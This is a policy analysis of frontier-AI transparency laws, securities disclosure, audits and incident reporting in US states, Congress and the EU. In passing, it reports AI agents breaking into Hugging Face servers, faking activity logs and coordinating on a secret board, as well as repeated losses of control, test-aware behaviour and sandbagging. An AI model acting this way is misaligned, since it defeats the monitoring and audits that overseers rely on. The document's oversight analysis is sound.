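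The State of AI points out that Anthropic's head of alignment science has publicly described the danger of AI in his own name. If Anthropic understated that danger to investors, the investors' lawyers could quote him against the company.

The prospectus covers finances better than a system card does, and finances affect whether a company will keep its safety promises. Anthropic has committed hundreds of billions of dollars to computing, some of which it must pay regardless of demand. In Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, the business plan depends on using AI to improve AI, and Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this. These pressures are relevant to judging whether the company would really delay a dangerous model.

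### What securities law adds

The potential damages are far larger than the penalties in the transparency laws. Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each (Scripps News, *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share*, 2026) and raised $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*), so it sold about 980 million shares. If Anthropic had hidden a serious incident from buyers in its prospectus and the shares fell to $73 when the incident became public, buyers could claim up to $10 a share, or about $9.8 billion in total. Settlements are usually much smaller, and the company could try to show that something else caused the fall. But even 1% of $9.8 billion would be 98 times California's maximum penalty for one violation.

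The rule on cybersecurity incidents could also fill a gap in the state laws, because it applies even if nobody has been hurt. In the earlier example, a developer's model weights are stolen on April 4, 2027. If that developer is listed and decides on Monday, April 5, that the theft is material, it must disclose the theft publicly by Friday, April 9, unless the US Attorney General finds that disclosure would threaten national security or public safety. Its report to the AI Office is due the same day, but that report is not public.

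The same rule would probably not cover a repeat of the Hugging Face break-in, because it applies to unauthorized events that endanger the company's own systems or the information in them. When a developer's agents attack someone else's servers, the developer's own systems may be unharmed, even if the attack seriously harms the victim.

Securities law can require less disclosure from a bigger company than from a smaller one about the same event. An incident that costs $500 million could ruin a startup, but Alphabet might reasonably consider it immaterial. SB 53, in contrast, puts heavier duties on large developers. Securities law also doesn't cover developers that raise no money from American investors.

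Anthropic's IPO suggests that warnings alone won't make investors demand more safety. The company told buyers that its technology could threaten humanity, and its shares still sold above the expected price range. Investors may have thought the danger was small, or that the potential profit was large enough to justify it, but it's impossible to tell which from the price.

Chakravorti proposes a separate "Public Risk Statement" on harms to people who aren't shareholders. Chakravorti created a register of AI harms that such a statement could draw on, and so has an interest in the idea, but it addresses a real omission. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' profits against the interests of the people its conduct affects. Delaware law requires the company to report to shareholders on how it has served those people, but the people themselves have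 no right to sue if it serves them badly.

Congress could also require companies to disclose specific safety facts in their ordinary securities filings, whether or not those facts are material. It did this for mines in 2010, and economists later linked the rule to fewer injuries. A similar rule for AI could require each listed developer to disclose how many critical safety incidents it had reported to the states, which would give the public a number that Cal OES has so far not provided.

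## Meeting state, federal and EU duties together

From January 2027, a developer that sells its models throughout the US and EU will have to comply with the laws of three states and the EU, and Congress is considering another set of rules. Most of the duties overlap. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026), a law firm's advice to clients, recommends building a single compliance program for the three states and basing incident plans on the strictest reporting deadline.

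The same approach covers much of the EU's Code of Practice. The states list subjects that a framework must address but don't limit how detailed it can be, so a framework that meets the Code's stricter standard can be used in all four places.

| | Duty | How the regimes compare | What the developer can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match | Safety framework | Same ten subjects in the states; the EU Code adds measurable risk tiers | Write it to the EU standard, publish it, and give the AI Office the unredacted text |
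| Match | Report on a new model | Nearly the same list in the states; the EU also wants reasons why the risk is acceptable | Publish one system card and write a confidential EU supplement |
| Differ in degree | Incident reports | 72 hours in New York and Illinois, 15 days in California, 2 to 15 days under the EU Code, which covers more kinds of incident | Keep one incident file and work to the earliest deadline |
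| Differ in degree | Internal-use summaries | Every three months by default in the states; no quarterly EU equivalent | Send the same summary to three agencies |
| Differ in degree | Registration | Every two years in New York, every year in Illinois, none in California | Renew both every year |
| Stand alone | Independent audit | Illinois only, from 2028 | Hire an auditor |
| Stand alone | EU notification, technical documentation, copyright policy, training-data summary | No counterpart in the three state laws | Prepare them separately |

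Outright conflicts are rare. The likeliest one concerns secrecy, since California doesn't accept compliance with foreign law as a reason to redact a document.

Using one framework to comply with several laws makes it more expensive to break. From 2028, breaking one commitment in the framework could violate all three state laws, for a combined maximum penalty of $3 million. Penalties rise for later violations in New York and Illinois, so a second breach could cost up to $7 million more.

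### How the state laws came to match

Since New York rewrote the RAISE Act in March 2026, its requirements for frameworks and transparency reports have been identical to California's, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The Illinois House then unanimously passed a bill based on the same template.

OpenAI encouraged this by endorsing the Illinois bill and, on the day the House passed it, releasing a Frontier Governance Framework designed to fit all three laws, Crowell & Moring reports. OpenAI calls its strategy "reverse federalism", in which states adopt compatible rules while Congress debates, and those rules eventually become the national standard. Nathan Calvin of Encode replied that this "seems kinda like normal federalism", The Next Web reports.

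Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the result as a "de facto national compliance standard". That seems right for the largest developers, which would gain little from writing a separate framework for each state. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* goes further and argues that the three laws together bring American regulation closer to the EU's AI Act. This is true of the kinds of documents companies must produce but less true of their content, because only the EU Code requires companies to determine that a model's risks are acceptable before they proceed.

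### What the remaining differences cost

A large developer on the default schedule will file 12 internal-use summaries a year, four in each of three states. A single national system would require only four. An incident that qualifies everywhere will require five reports: one each to Cal OES, New York's new office and the EU's AI Office, and two in Illinois, to the emergency agency and the Attorney General. The extra copies are a minor expense for a company with over $500 million in revenue. Deciding within 72 hours whether an event meets each of several definitions is harder, and a shared template doesn't help much with that decision.

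More companies will have to make such decisions. Crowell & Moring cites projections that about 30 models will exceed 10^26 operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, up from a handful in mid-2026.

The laws could also diverge. Morrison Foerster notes that New York's office can impose additional reporting or publication requirements by regulation, so the state could depart from California's rules without passing another law. OpenAI has asked California to cover dangerous conduct by models still in training. Connecticut has adopted its own law, SB 5, which regulates frontier developers among other things, according to Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026).

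### How the equivalence clauses work

All three states have an *equivalence clause*, which lets a developer satisfy a state duty by complying with a federal rule that the state has recognized. California's clause covers only incident reporting. The text of SB 53 on Counsel Stack sets out the procedure:

1. Cal OES adopts a regulation that recognizes a federal law, regulation or guidance document. The federal standards for reporting critical safety incidents must be substantially equivalent to California's or stricter, and the document must be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk.
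2. The developer declares to Cal OES that it intends to rely on the federal rule.
3. California then treats the developer as complying with its incident-reporting section to the extent that the developer meets the federal standards.
4. If the developer breaks the federal rule, it also violates SB 53.
5. The arrangement ends when the developer withdraws its declaration or Cal OES revokes its recognition. Cal OES must do so if the federal rule no longer qualifies.

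The federal rule doesn't have to require developers to send any reports to California, so the state might not learn of incidents that developers now report to it directly. Reports to the EU can't qualify, however thorough, because the clause covers only federal rules.

Relying on a stricter rule can leave a developer worse off. If Cal OES recognized a federal rule with a 72-hour deadline, a developer that relied on it and reported an incident on the fifth day would violate California law, even though the report would have met California's own 15-day deadline. Voluntary federal guidance also becomes binding on a developer that declares reliance on it. These risks don't seem worth taking to avoid a filing that needs only a few facts.

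In New York, the new office in the Department of Financial Services decides which federal rules qualify, and developers declare to that office that they are relying on one. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, Illinois also requires the federal standard to mandate independent audits at least as rigorous as the state's own. A federal rule that dealt only with incidents could therefore qualify in California and New York but not in Illinois.

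No state appears to have recognized a federal rule yet, and there are few federal rules to recognize. An executive order of December 2025 directed the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to consider a national reporting standard for AI models that would override state laws. In July 2026, the law firm Crowell & Moring reported that the FCC had not yet acted and doubted that such a standard would survive in court without clearer authority from Congress.

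Another candidate is the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA). It will require companies in critical sectors to report major cyber incidents within 72 hours, but only once a final regulation takes effect. The federal cybersecurity agency proposed one in 2024 and missed its October 2025 deadline for finishing it. Even a finished rule would match the state laws poorly, because it would cover cyberattacks on a company's systems but usually not a model that deceived its own developer.

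### What Congress is considering

The main federal bill is the FRONTIER Act. Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-CA) and Lori Trahan (D-MA) introduced it with four colleagues on July 23, 2026, and the House referred it to two committees, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

It grew out of a June discussion draft of nearly 300 pages called the Great American AI Act. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) shows that the draft already included the familiar safety frameworks, transparency reports and incident reports, with the incident reports going to the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation. IAPP's *A View from DC* found the draft's scope remarkably similar to that of the three state laws.

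The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) keeps much of the state template, including the 10^26 threshold and the quarterly internal-use summaries, but changes several important details:

| | State laws | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the duties of a large developer | Over $500 million in revenue in the previous year | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years |
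| Weight theft and loss of control | Reportable only after a death or injury | Reportable without any harm |
| Incident deadline | 15 days in California; 72 hours in New York and Illinois | 72 hours |
| Content of frameworks | Developer chooses its standards | Commerce Department sets minimum requirements |
| Redacted documents | Developer keeps the original | Developer also sends the original to the Commerce Department |
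| False statements | Any materially misleading statement on the listed subjects | Mainly knowing misstatements in transparency reports |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million, or $3 million for later violations in New York and Illinois | $1 million, with each day a separate violation |

The incident definition is the biggest improvement. In the earlier example of a theft on April 4, 2027, the developer would have to report by April 7, before anyone died and two days before its EU report was due. The bill would probably also have covered the Hugging Face break-in, though OpenAI could still have disputed the term "loss of control", which the bill doesn't define.

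The spending test would cover many of the well-funded laboratories that the states treat as small, though it wouldn't cover a laboratory with no revenue. Daily penalties would make clear how to count a violation that lasts for months. The bill would also extend penalties to smaller frontier developers. Its rule on false statements is weaker than the states' version because it wouldn't cover a misleading interview or blog post.

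State attorneys general could opt in to receive the incident reports and internal-use summaries, and could sue over violations. But a state's case would pause if the US Attorney General brought one over the same violations, so an administration friendly to a developer could delay the state's case by filing its own and pursuing it slowly.

In return, the bill would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning transparency, audits or incident reporting on catastrophic risk. It is unclear whether "new" protects laws that states have already passed. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, a favorable analysis, describes the bill as taking precedence over new state laws. But the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the kind of statutes the clause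 targets. If the sponsors want to override those three laws, they should name them in the text, because a court could otherwise leave all three in force.

Timing is also a problem. If the bill became law on March 1, 2027, its ban on state rules would take effect immediately, but the Commerce Department would have until August 28 to open its incident-reporting channel, and large developers would have until March 1, 2028, to publish their frameworks. If the ban covered existing state laws, almost six months could pass with no working channel for mandatory incident reports. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warned of this kind of gap in its review of a June proposal by OpenAI. Congress could avoid this gap by keeping the state duties in force until the federal ones begin.

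Other proposals are less settled. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators want to impose a duty of care on AI companies, override state AI laws and let the federal government block unsafe models. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The draft would override some state laws, but Anthropic called that wording "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

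None of these is close to becoming law. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by September 17 (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The FRONTIER Act will expire with the current Congress in early January unless both chambers pass it first. OpenAI's global affairs chief, Chris Lehane, expects a national law in the first part of 2027, The Next Web reports.

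### One standard or several?

Supporters of a single standard mostly argue that complying with many laws is a burden. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, presents the bill as a way to prevent a patchwork of state regulations. Representative Scott Peters, a Democratic co-sponsor, contrasts it with a "fifty-state patchwork" in a statement on Capitol Releases. OpenAI also wants a national law with mandatory safety standards, and CSIS suggests the state laws could serve as a blueprint for one.

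The patchwork argument is fairly weak for frontier reporting today because the three main laws are so similar. The Institute for Family Studies' *Patchwork or Consensus* similarly finds a growing consensus among state AI laws more broadly, based on those enacted from 2023 to 2025. The patchwork argument would become stronger if New York used its rulemaking power freely or ten more states wrote their own definitions of an incident.

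A better argument for a national standard is that incident reports are more useful when collected in one place. If two companies suffer similar thefts and one reports to California while the other reports to Illinois, neither state may notice the connection. A federal agency that received both reports could warn every other developer and draw on intelligence that state emergency offices don't have.

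The June draft would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). During the debate over it, Representative Chip Roy, a conservative Texas Republican, called federal preemption a "non-starter", as the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports. The Institute for Law & AI opposed passing the draft as written but thought a similar bill with a narrower override and somewhat stronger federal powers would be an excellent first step. The FRONTIER Act's override covers fewer subjects than the draft's but has no end date.

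The FRONTIER Act's contents are good evidence for letting states differ. The bill includes a 72-hour deadline and registration, which New York had already adopted, and audits and machine-readable summaries, which Illinois had added. If Congress had frozen the rules when California passed SB 53, states couldn't have tried any of these.

A federal minimum that let states require more would keep that possibility open while putting every incident report in one place. Companies would lose the certainty of a single set of rules, but a shared filing portal could spare them most duplicate paperwork.

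## Checking whether disclosures are true

A state can penalize a false statement only after someone discovers it is false. Outsiders can catch some problems by comparing two versions of a framework or looking for a missing system card, but most of the evidence is on the developer's computers. California and New York require large developers to describe how they use outside evaluators, but not to hire any. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls this "a self-described policy commitment".

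Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that publishing more documents wouldn't solve the problem, because many of the important details are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret. They want independent auditors to see the confidential material and publish their conclusions. Several of these researchers work for organizations that could carry out such audits, including METR, so they have some stake in the proposal. But companies already give financial auditors access to confidential records on much the same terms.

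### Four questions for a checker

Suppose a developer's system card describes a filter for questions about biological weapons, reports that the filtered model helped almost nobody in a test, and concludes that the risk is low. A checker could ask four questions about it:

| Question | Useful evidence | Access the checker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Did the company do what it says? | Release checklists, deployment logs, records of decisions | Internal documents and staff |
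| Are its test results right? | Repeated tests, original answers and scores | The same model version, with filters the checker can turn off |
| Is anything important missing? | A list of all models, computing records, past incidents | The whole company, including unreleased models |
| Do its conclusions follow? | The full argument and any evidence against it | Unredacted reports, specialists, freedom to disagree in public |

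An auditor can check what a company did mostly by reading records and interviewing staff. If the company's framework promises that a committee will review the tests before release, the auditor can ask for the minutes and see whether the committee met before the launch. Interviews can help show whether staff follow the written procedure.

An auditor checking a company's test results needs access to the model the company tested. The public can't repeat a biology test on the unfiltered model, and the version on sale may have changed since the company ran its tests. The auditor also needs the original answers. If the company reports that 18 of 30 people succeeded, the auditor should read all 30 answers and score them again.

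Omissions are much harder to find, because an auditor can't ask for a document without knowing it exists. Brundage and colleagues warn of "portfolio blindness", in which an auditor confirms that the best-known model is under control but never sees a riskier one the company uses internally. One remedy is compute accounting, which tracks how a company uses its chips. Suppose a developer runs 100,000 chips for 90 days, or 216 million chip-hours, and can account for 180 million. If each chip does 10^15 useful operations a second, the other 36 million chip-hours are enough for about 1.3 × 10^26 operations, more than the state threshold for a frontier model. The chips may have been idle, but the auditor now knows to ask about them. Employees who know of a hidden model can also report it, and the state laws protect some of them from retaliation.

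Even accurate results can support a bad argument. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat window may still cause harm inside software that lets it take many steps on its own. A company may also protect its public product well but its model weights badly, so the safeguards in the system card would be useless if someone stole the weights. An auditor can't judge the conclusion without seeing the parts of the argument that the company withheld. For example, Anthropic redacted many of the measures that would help show whether AI has doubled the company's pace of research.

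### The audit Illinois will require

Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The requirement takes effect on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company becomes a large frontier developer, whichever is later. A company that becomes a large frontier developer on January 1, 2029, would need to hire an auditor every year, starting April 1, 2029.

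The Illinois General Assembly set these conditions:

- *Independence*: Neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The company may pay the auditor, but the fee can't depend on the findings.
- *Competence*: The auditor must have experience of employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier safety.
- *Access*: The auditor gets all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of published documents. The company may insist that the auditor read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking.
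- *Contents*: The report must describe whether the company has substantially complied, explain any material deviations and assess internal controls in detail. It must also cover the auditor's methods and conflicts of interest.
- *Publication*: The company has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy, and to send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General.

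If an auditor delivers its report on September 1, 2028, the company must publish it by October 1. The two state offices can ask for the report, but the statute entitles them only to a redacted version. A company could therefore hide some of the evidence from its regulator as well as the public, although the law allows redactions only for certain reasons. The Attorney General might still get the full text through an investigation.

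The Act limits the audit to compliance with Section 10, although Levi and colleagues describe it as covering the whole Act. Section 10 contains the rules on frameworks, transparency reports, internal-use summaries and false statements. Incident reporting is in Section 15, so the auditor doesn't have to check whether the company reported every critical safety incident. The auditor does have to check whether the company followed its own framework, which must describe how the company identifies and responds to incidents.

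The audit could be fairly demanding because it covers the false-statement rule. An auditor can't tell whether a company has misled people about catastrophic risk just by confirming that the right documents exist, so a conscientious one would test some of the claims. But the statute doesn't clearly stop a lazier auditor from checking off the ten framework subjects and concluding that the company had "substantially complied". It also doesn't mention testing models, and a company could argue that the model isn't one of the "materials" the auditor may see.

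### California's rules for auditors

California enacted two laws about AI auditors on September 9, 2026, but neither makes a frontier developer hire one.

SB 813 creates a state designation, "independent verification organization," for auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028, to publish the criteria. The agency must consider an applicant's methods, technical staff, conflicts of interest and independence from the companies it assesses. It must also decide how to suspend organizations that fall short. Each organization must report yearly on its methods and funding, but not on its audit findings. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, a press release from the office of the bill's author, Sen. Jerry McNerney, describes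 the framework as voluntary.

Older accounts of SB 813 describe a much stronger bill than the one that became law. One version would have made courts presume that a developer had taken reasonable care if an approved organization had certified its model (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). A later version would have created a state commission to write safety standards (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 813*, 2026). Lawmakers dropped both ideas. Under the final law, an audit that follows an identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. This gives companies less reason to hire an auditor, but it also keeps them from securing legal protection by hiring a lenient one.

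AB 1405 regulates auditors whether or not they have the designation. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) requires the Government Operations Agency to open a public registry by January 1, 2029. From that date, only registered auditors may sell or conduct audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state law. Auditors may not assess their own work or assign anyone to an audit who, in the previous 12 months, had a significant role at the company in the subject of the audit. Licensed accountants can follow their profession's standards instead.

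The audit report must disclose its limitations, including material gaps in the auditor's access. But the report goes to the company, and AB 1405 doesn't require anyone to publish it.

Lawmakers also weakened the rule on auditors taking jobs at companies they audit. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) analyzes the 2025 version, which barred auditors from working for a company within 12 months of auditing it. The final law only stops individuals from seeking or accepting a job there while they are taking part in the audit, so they could apply as soon as it ends.

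### The Commission's own evaluations

Article 92 of the EU's AI Act lets the regulator, the AI Office, evaluate a general-purpose model if the documents it has requested aren't enough to judge compliance. It can also do so to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel. The Commission may appoint independent experts and request access to the model through an API or other technical means, including source code. It has had these powers since August 2, 2026, and can fine a company that refuses access.

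The Commission doesn't have to rely on an auditor that the company chose, which is a big advantage over the Illinois system. But it checks only when it decides to, whereas the Illinois audits will happen every year even if nobody suspects a problem. The Act's research exemption may also put some unreleased models outside the Commission's authority.

### What outside checks have found

In the best-known outside check so far, METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, investigated the July 2026 Hugging Face break-in. No law required the investigation, but OpenAI chose to let them in. They learned things outsiders couldn't have discovered alone, including that agents had faked parts of their activity logs. Mission Local reports that about 1,200 agents found a secret message board and 700 joined the attack.

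The investigators agreed to cover only 18 days, from June 26 to July 13, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to investigate how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, or how well the company had investigated and fixed the problem. The June 27 alert fell within the 18 days, but whether staff were right to let the testing continue was the kind of question they had agreed not to investigate. The public therefore got a good independent account of what the agents did, but not of how the company handled it.

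In October 2026, METR also reported gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal AI agents.

That month, contact with METR became part of a dispute over OpenAI's firing of three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Chan (2026) reports in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that OpenAI said it fired them for a "breach of trust" after an investigation found that they had violated policies on handling sensitive information. The company denied that the firings were about safety concerns or speaking out.

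The researchers dispute this account. Korbak said OpenAI told him the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He also said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to preserve the ability to monitor AI. The researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups said he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes the company fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

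OpenAI didn't specify what information the researchers had mishandled, so outsiders can't tell which account is right. Both could be partly true, since people can break a confidentiality rule while doing valuable safety work. The researchers also fear that the company's messages about the firings have discouraged open disagreement. If they are right, future audits will be less informative, because engineers who aren't sure what they may tell an outside evaluator will probably say less. Illinois's ban on retaliation may not help much, because it protects safety staff who report dangers or violations to the state, federal authorities or certain people inside the company, but not those who report them to outside auditors.

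The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes a June 2026 proposal from Anthropic that would give evaluators better terms. Evaluators would see unredacted risk reports, have access to the company's most capable models, and publish a review that covers whether the redactions were appropriate. They could generally publish anything that wasn't confidential, including complaints about how the company had treated them.

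### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance to show how much confidence an audit's findings deserve. The levels would distinguish, for example, an auditor who finds no problems after testing a model for three weeks from one who finds none after three years inside the company.

Suppose a company claims that "safeguard Y was active at launch", where Y is a filter that blocks requests for help with biological weapons. The company launched its model on March 1 but forgot to turn Y on for business customers until March 4. The table applies the four levels to that mistake, with rough cost estimates from Brundage and colleagues.

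| Level | How the auditor would check Y | Would the auditor find the mistake? | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Spend a few weeks sending test requests; take the company's word that customers got the same setup | Probably not | $300,000–$600,000 |
| 2: moderate | Spend months reading release checklists and samples of logs, interviewing staff and confirming that customers have the model it tested | Yes, if the samples include business customers on the first three days | $1 million or more |
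| 3: high | Monitor the company's systems continuously, over several years | Yes, probably on March 1 | Several million dollars a year |
| 4: very high | Also use tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and surprise inspections by independent teams | Yes, almost certainly | Several million dollars a year |

If the company knew about the gap and altered its deployment log to hide it, a level 2 auditor who relied on that log would probably confirm the false claim. A level 3 auditor would have its own monitoring data to compare with the log, so the company would have to tamper with that too. A level 4 auditor assumes that the company may attempt such tampering. Brundage and colleagues think level 4 audits may eventually be necessary to verify agreements between the United States and China.

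In January 2026, they considered level 1 achievable and expected level 2 to be ready by the middle of the year with some investment. They thought level 3 might be possible in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027, but only if significant investments began soon. They recommended level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Cost is a weak objection to level 2, since $1 million is at most 0.2% of a large frontier developer's annual revenue.

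Illinois doesn't specify a level. The auditor's access to unredacted documents and its duty to assess internal controls suggest something like level 2. But the Act sets no minimum length for an audit, so companies may try to use a less thorough one.

### Where audits can fail

A model may behave better when it recognizes a test. Suppose it does something dangerous in one of every 1,000 ordinary sessions, and an auditor runs 2,000 test sessions. If the model can't tell that these are tests, the auditor has about a 14% chance of seeing nothing wrong. If the model recognizes 90% of them and behaves perfectly in those, the chance rises to 82%. Models can also "sandbag", or deliberately do badly on a test to hide an ability. Auditors can look for this by examining the model's internal workings, but they can't do that through an ordinary customer account.

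Audit results also go out of date quickly. Illinois requires only a yearly audit, and at the recent pace of its Fable releases, Anthropic would release four or five versions between audits. The same model can also become more dangerous if staff relax a filter or give it a new tool. Brundage and colleagues want findings to expire when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. They would review slow-changing things such as governance once or twice a year, carry out extra reviews after releases and incidents, and monitor the model's behavior automatically.

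The Illinois law requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but frontier AI safety has no agreed auditing standard yet. The Business Software Alliance, an industry group, raised this problem when it opposed AB 1405 in 2025, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee. It also complained that the field lacked rules of professional conduct and enough resources. AB 1405 now includes some rules of conduct, but it requires auditors to follow recognized standards only "to the extent appropriate standards are available", wording that largely reflects the group's main objection.

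California's criteria for verification organizations are due on the day the Illinois audit duty begins, and its registry is due a year later, so they may come too late to help the first auditors. Those auditors will have to work out much of the method themselves, but Illinois requires them to describe it, which lets others criticize it.

Qualified people are scarce and often move between companies, research groups and government. Of the people who worked on the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify*, one is now at Anthropic, another at OpenAI and a third at Cal OES. Strict conflict-of-interest rules are hard to write because each one would exclude some of the few people who could do the work. These moves are not improper, and Cal OES needs the expertise.

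Payment may be the easiest of these problems to fix. In Illinois, companies will choose and pay their own auditors. The ban on fees that depend on the findings removes the most direct pressure on auditors. But an auditor with only three or four possible clients will still want to keep them, and a company that dislikes a harsh report can hire someone else the next year. Brundage and colleagues recommend standard contract terms to stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and say that at level 3 the money must come from someone other than the audited company. From 2027, Illinois will charge large developers for the cost of running its law. Lawmakers could add the cost of audits to that charge and let the state choose the auditors.

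## What regulators do with the reports

Auditors will examine a developer once a year, but an incident report can arrive on any day, and someone must then decide how urgent it is. The three state laws specify in some detail when a company must file but require much less of the agency that receives the report. In California, Cal OES must review each incident report from a developer and produce an annual summary of those it has reviewed, and it decides almost everything that happens in between.

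### The path of a report

The California column below is based on SB 53's reporting section, as reproduced by Counsel Stack. The New York column is based on the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, and the Illinois column on the Illinois General Assembly's text.

| Step | Cal OES | New York's new office (from 2027) | Illinois's emergency agency (from 2027) | AI Office |
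|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intake | Runs a secure portal for developers and the public | Must set up a similar channel | Must set one up, consulting the Attorney General | Receives reports on the Commission's template |
| Triage | Must review developers' reports; may review the public's | Same | Same, and the Attorney General must also review developers' reports | No fixed deadline for reviewing a report |
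| Follow-up questions | May ask, but has no express power to compel an answer | May require follow-up reports by regulation | As in California | May demand information, with fines for false answers |
| Warning other bodies | May send reports to the Legislature, the Governor, federal government and state agencies | May send reports to any government body | As in California | May work with national authorities |
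| Investigation | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General | AI Office evaluates; Commission can fine |
| Lessons for rules | Yearly report from January 1, 2027 | Yearly report from January 1, 2028, with any recommended changes to the law | Yearly report from January 1, 2029, with any recommended changes to the law | No required yearly report on incidents |

Cal OES runs its portal through the California Cybersecurity Integration Center, the state's hub for information on cyber threats. The center is a sensible place to send a report about stolen model weights, but a less obvious one for a report that a model helped someone make a pathogen.

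The state laws don't explain how to sort reports by urgency, and *Trust but Verify* lists triage among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risk for years. Suppose Cal OES receives two reports of deception on the same morning, one about a model the developer deleted a month ago and one about a model whose agents still have access to another company's servers. The second report is more urgent, but the state's form has no question about whether the danger continues or who else is exposed. Unless the developer volunteers those facts, someone at Cal OES has to call and ask.

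The company could refuse to answer, and Cal OES could then pass the report to the Attorney General, who can issue a subpoena. That would turn a safety question into a legal investigation. New York can avoid this because its office may write rules requiring post-incident follow-ups, according to a bill summary by PolicyRisk. The AI Office can already demand any information it needs to judge compliance.

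Delays can do the most harm when they hold up warnings to others. In October 1974, a United Airlines crew misread an ambiguous approach procedure near Washington and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots, but no system existed for telling other airlines. Six weeks later, a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

The state laws' rules on sharing reports don't mention other developers or the companies that a model might attack next. Cal OES could probably issue a general warning that left out the source, but it doesn't have to. It is unclear whether California's "appropriate state agencies" include those of other states. New York's wording, "other governmental entities", is broader and also covers internal-use summaries. If New York recognizes a federal reporting rule, developers that rely on it must still send the state copies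 of their federal reports, which California doesn't require.

None of the three laws sets a staffing level. New York and Illinois will charge large developers a fee to cover the cost, so they should find it easier to hire specialists than California, which has no such fee. In 2025, the European Commission counted more than 125 people in the AI Office, though many of them work on other parts of the AI Act or on promoting AI.

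### What has arrived so far

California has not published how many incident reports it has received. The European Commission has publicly confirmed one report, OpenAI's filing about the German wiki. Reporting to New York and Illinois does not begin until January.

A much larger number has come from outside the reporting system. OpenAI told California's Attorney General that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which the state filed against the company in November. OpenAI may not have been required to report any of these incidents, because SB 53 counts a loss of control only if it causes death or injury. The Attorney General's office could therefore have a list of 80 incidents that were never reported to the state office that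 collects them.

In its first annual report, Cal OES must give California's Legislature and Governor "anonymized and aggregated" information about the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. The state's register, California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, gives the due date as January 1, 2027, and lists no filing yet. Cal OES testified in August that the Hugging Face break-in didn't meet the reporting threshold. If it keeps to that view, its report on 2026 may omit the best-known AI incident of the year.

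The law doesn't prohibit Cal OES from publishing how many reports it received, how many it judged to fall short of the definition and which condition those reports failed. Readers could then tell whether a low incident count reflected few incidents or a narrow definition. Cal OES must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but a count of rejected reports is unlikely to do that.

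Illinois's report will come two years later, although companies must start reporting incidents there in January 2027. The state might not publicly mention an incident from that month for almost two years. Illinois and New York will both require their agencies to recommend changes to the law if they see a need. Cal OES, which reads California's incident reports, has no such duty. California instead asks its Department of Technology to review the definitions of who is covered and suggest improvements.

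### The AI Office questions OpenAI and Anthropic

Both companies had told EU officials about their incidents by the autumn, but the Commission wanted more detail. In October, it sent them formal requests for information. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes this as the first test of the rules.

*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in their risk assessment, security and safety practices. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. Since it had to ask how many incidents there were, it can't have learned the number from incident reports.

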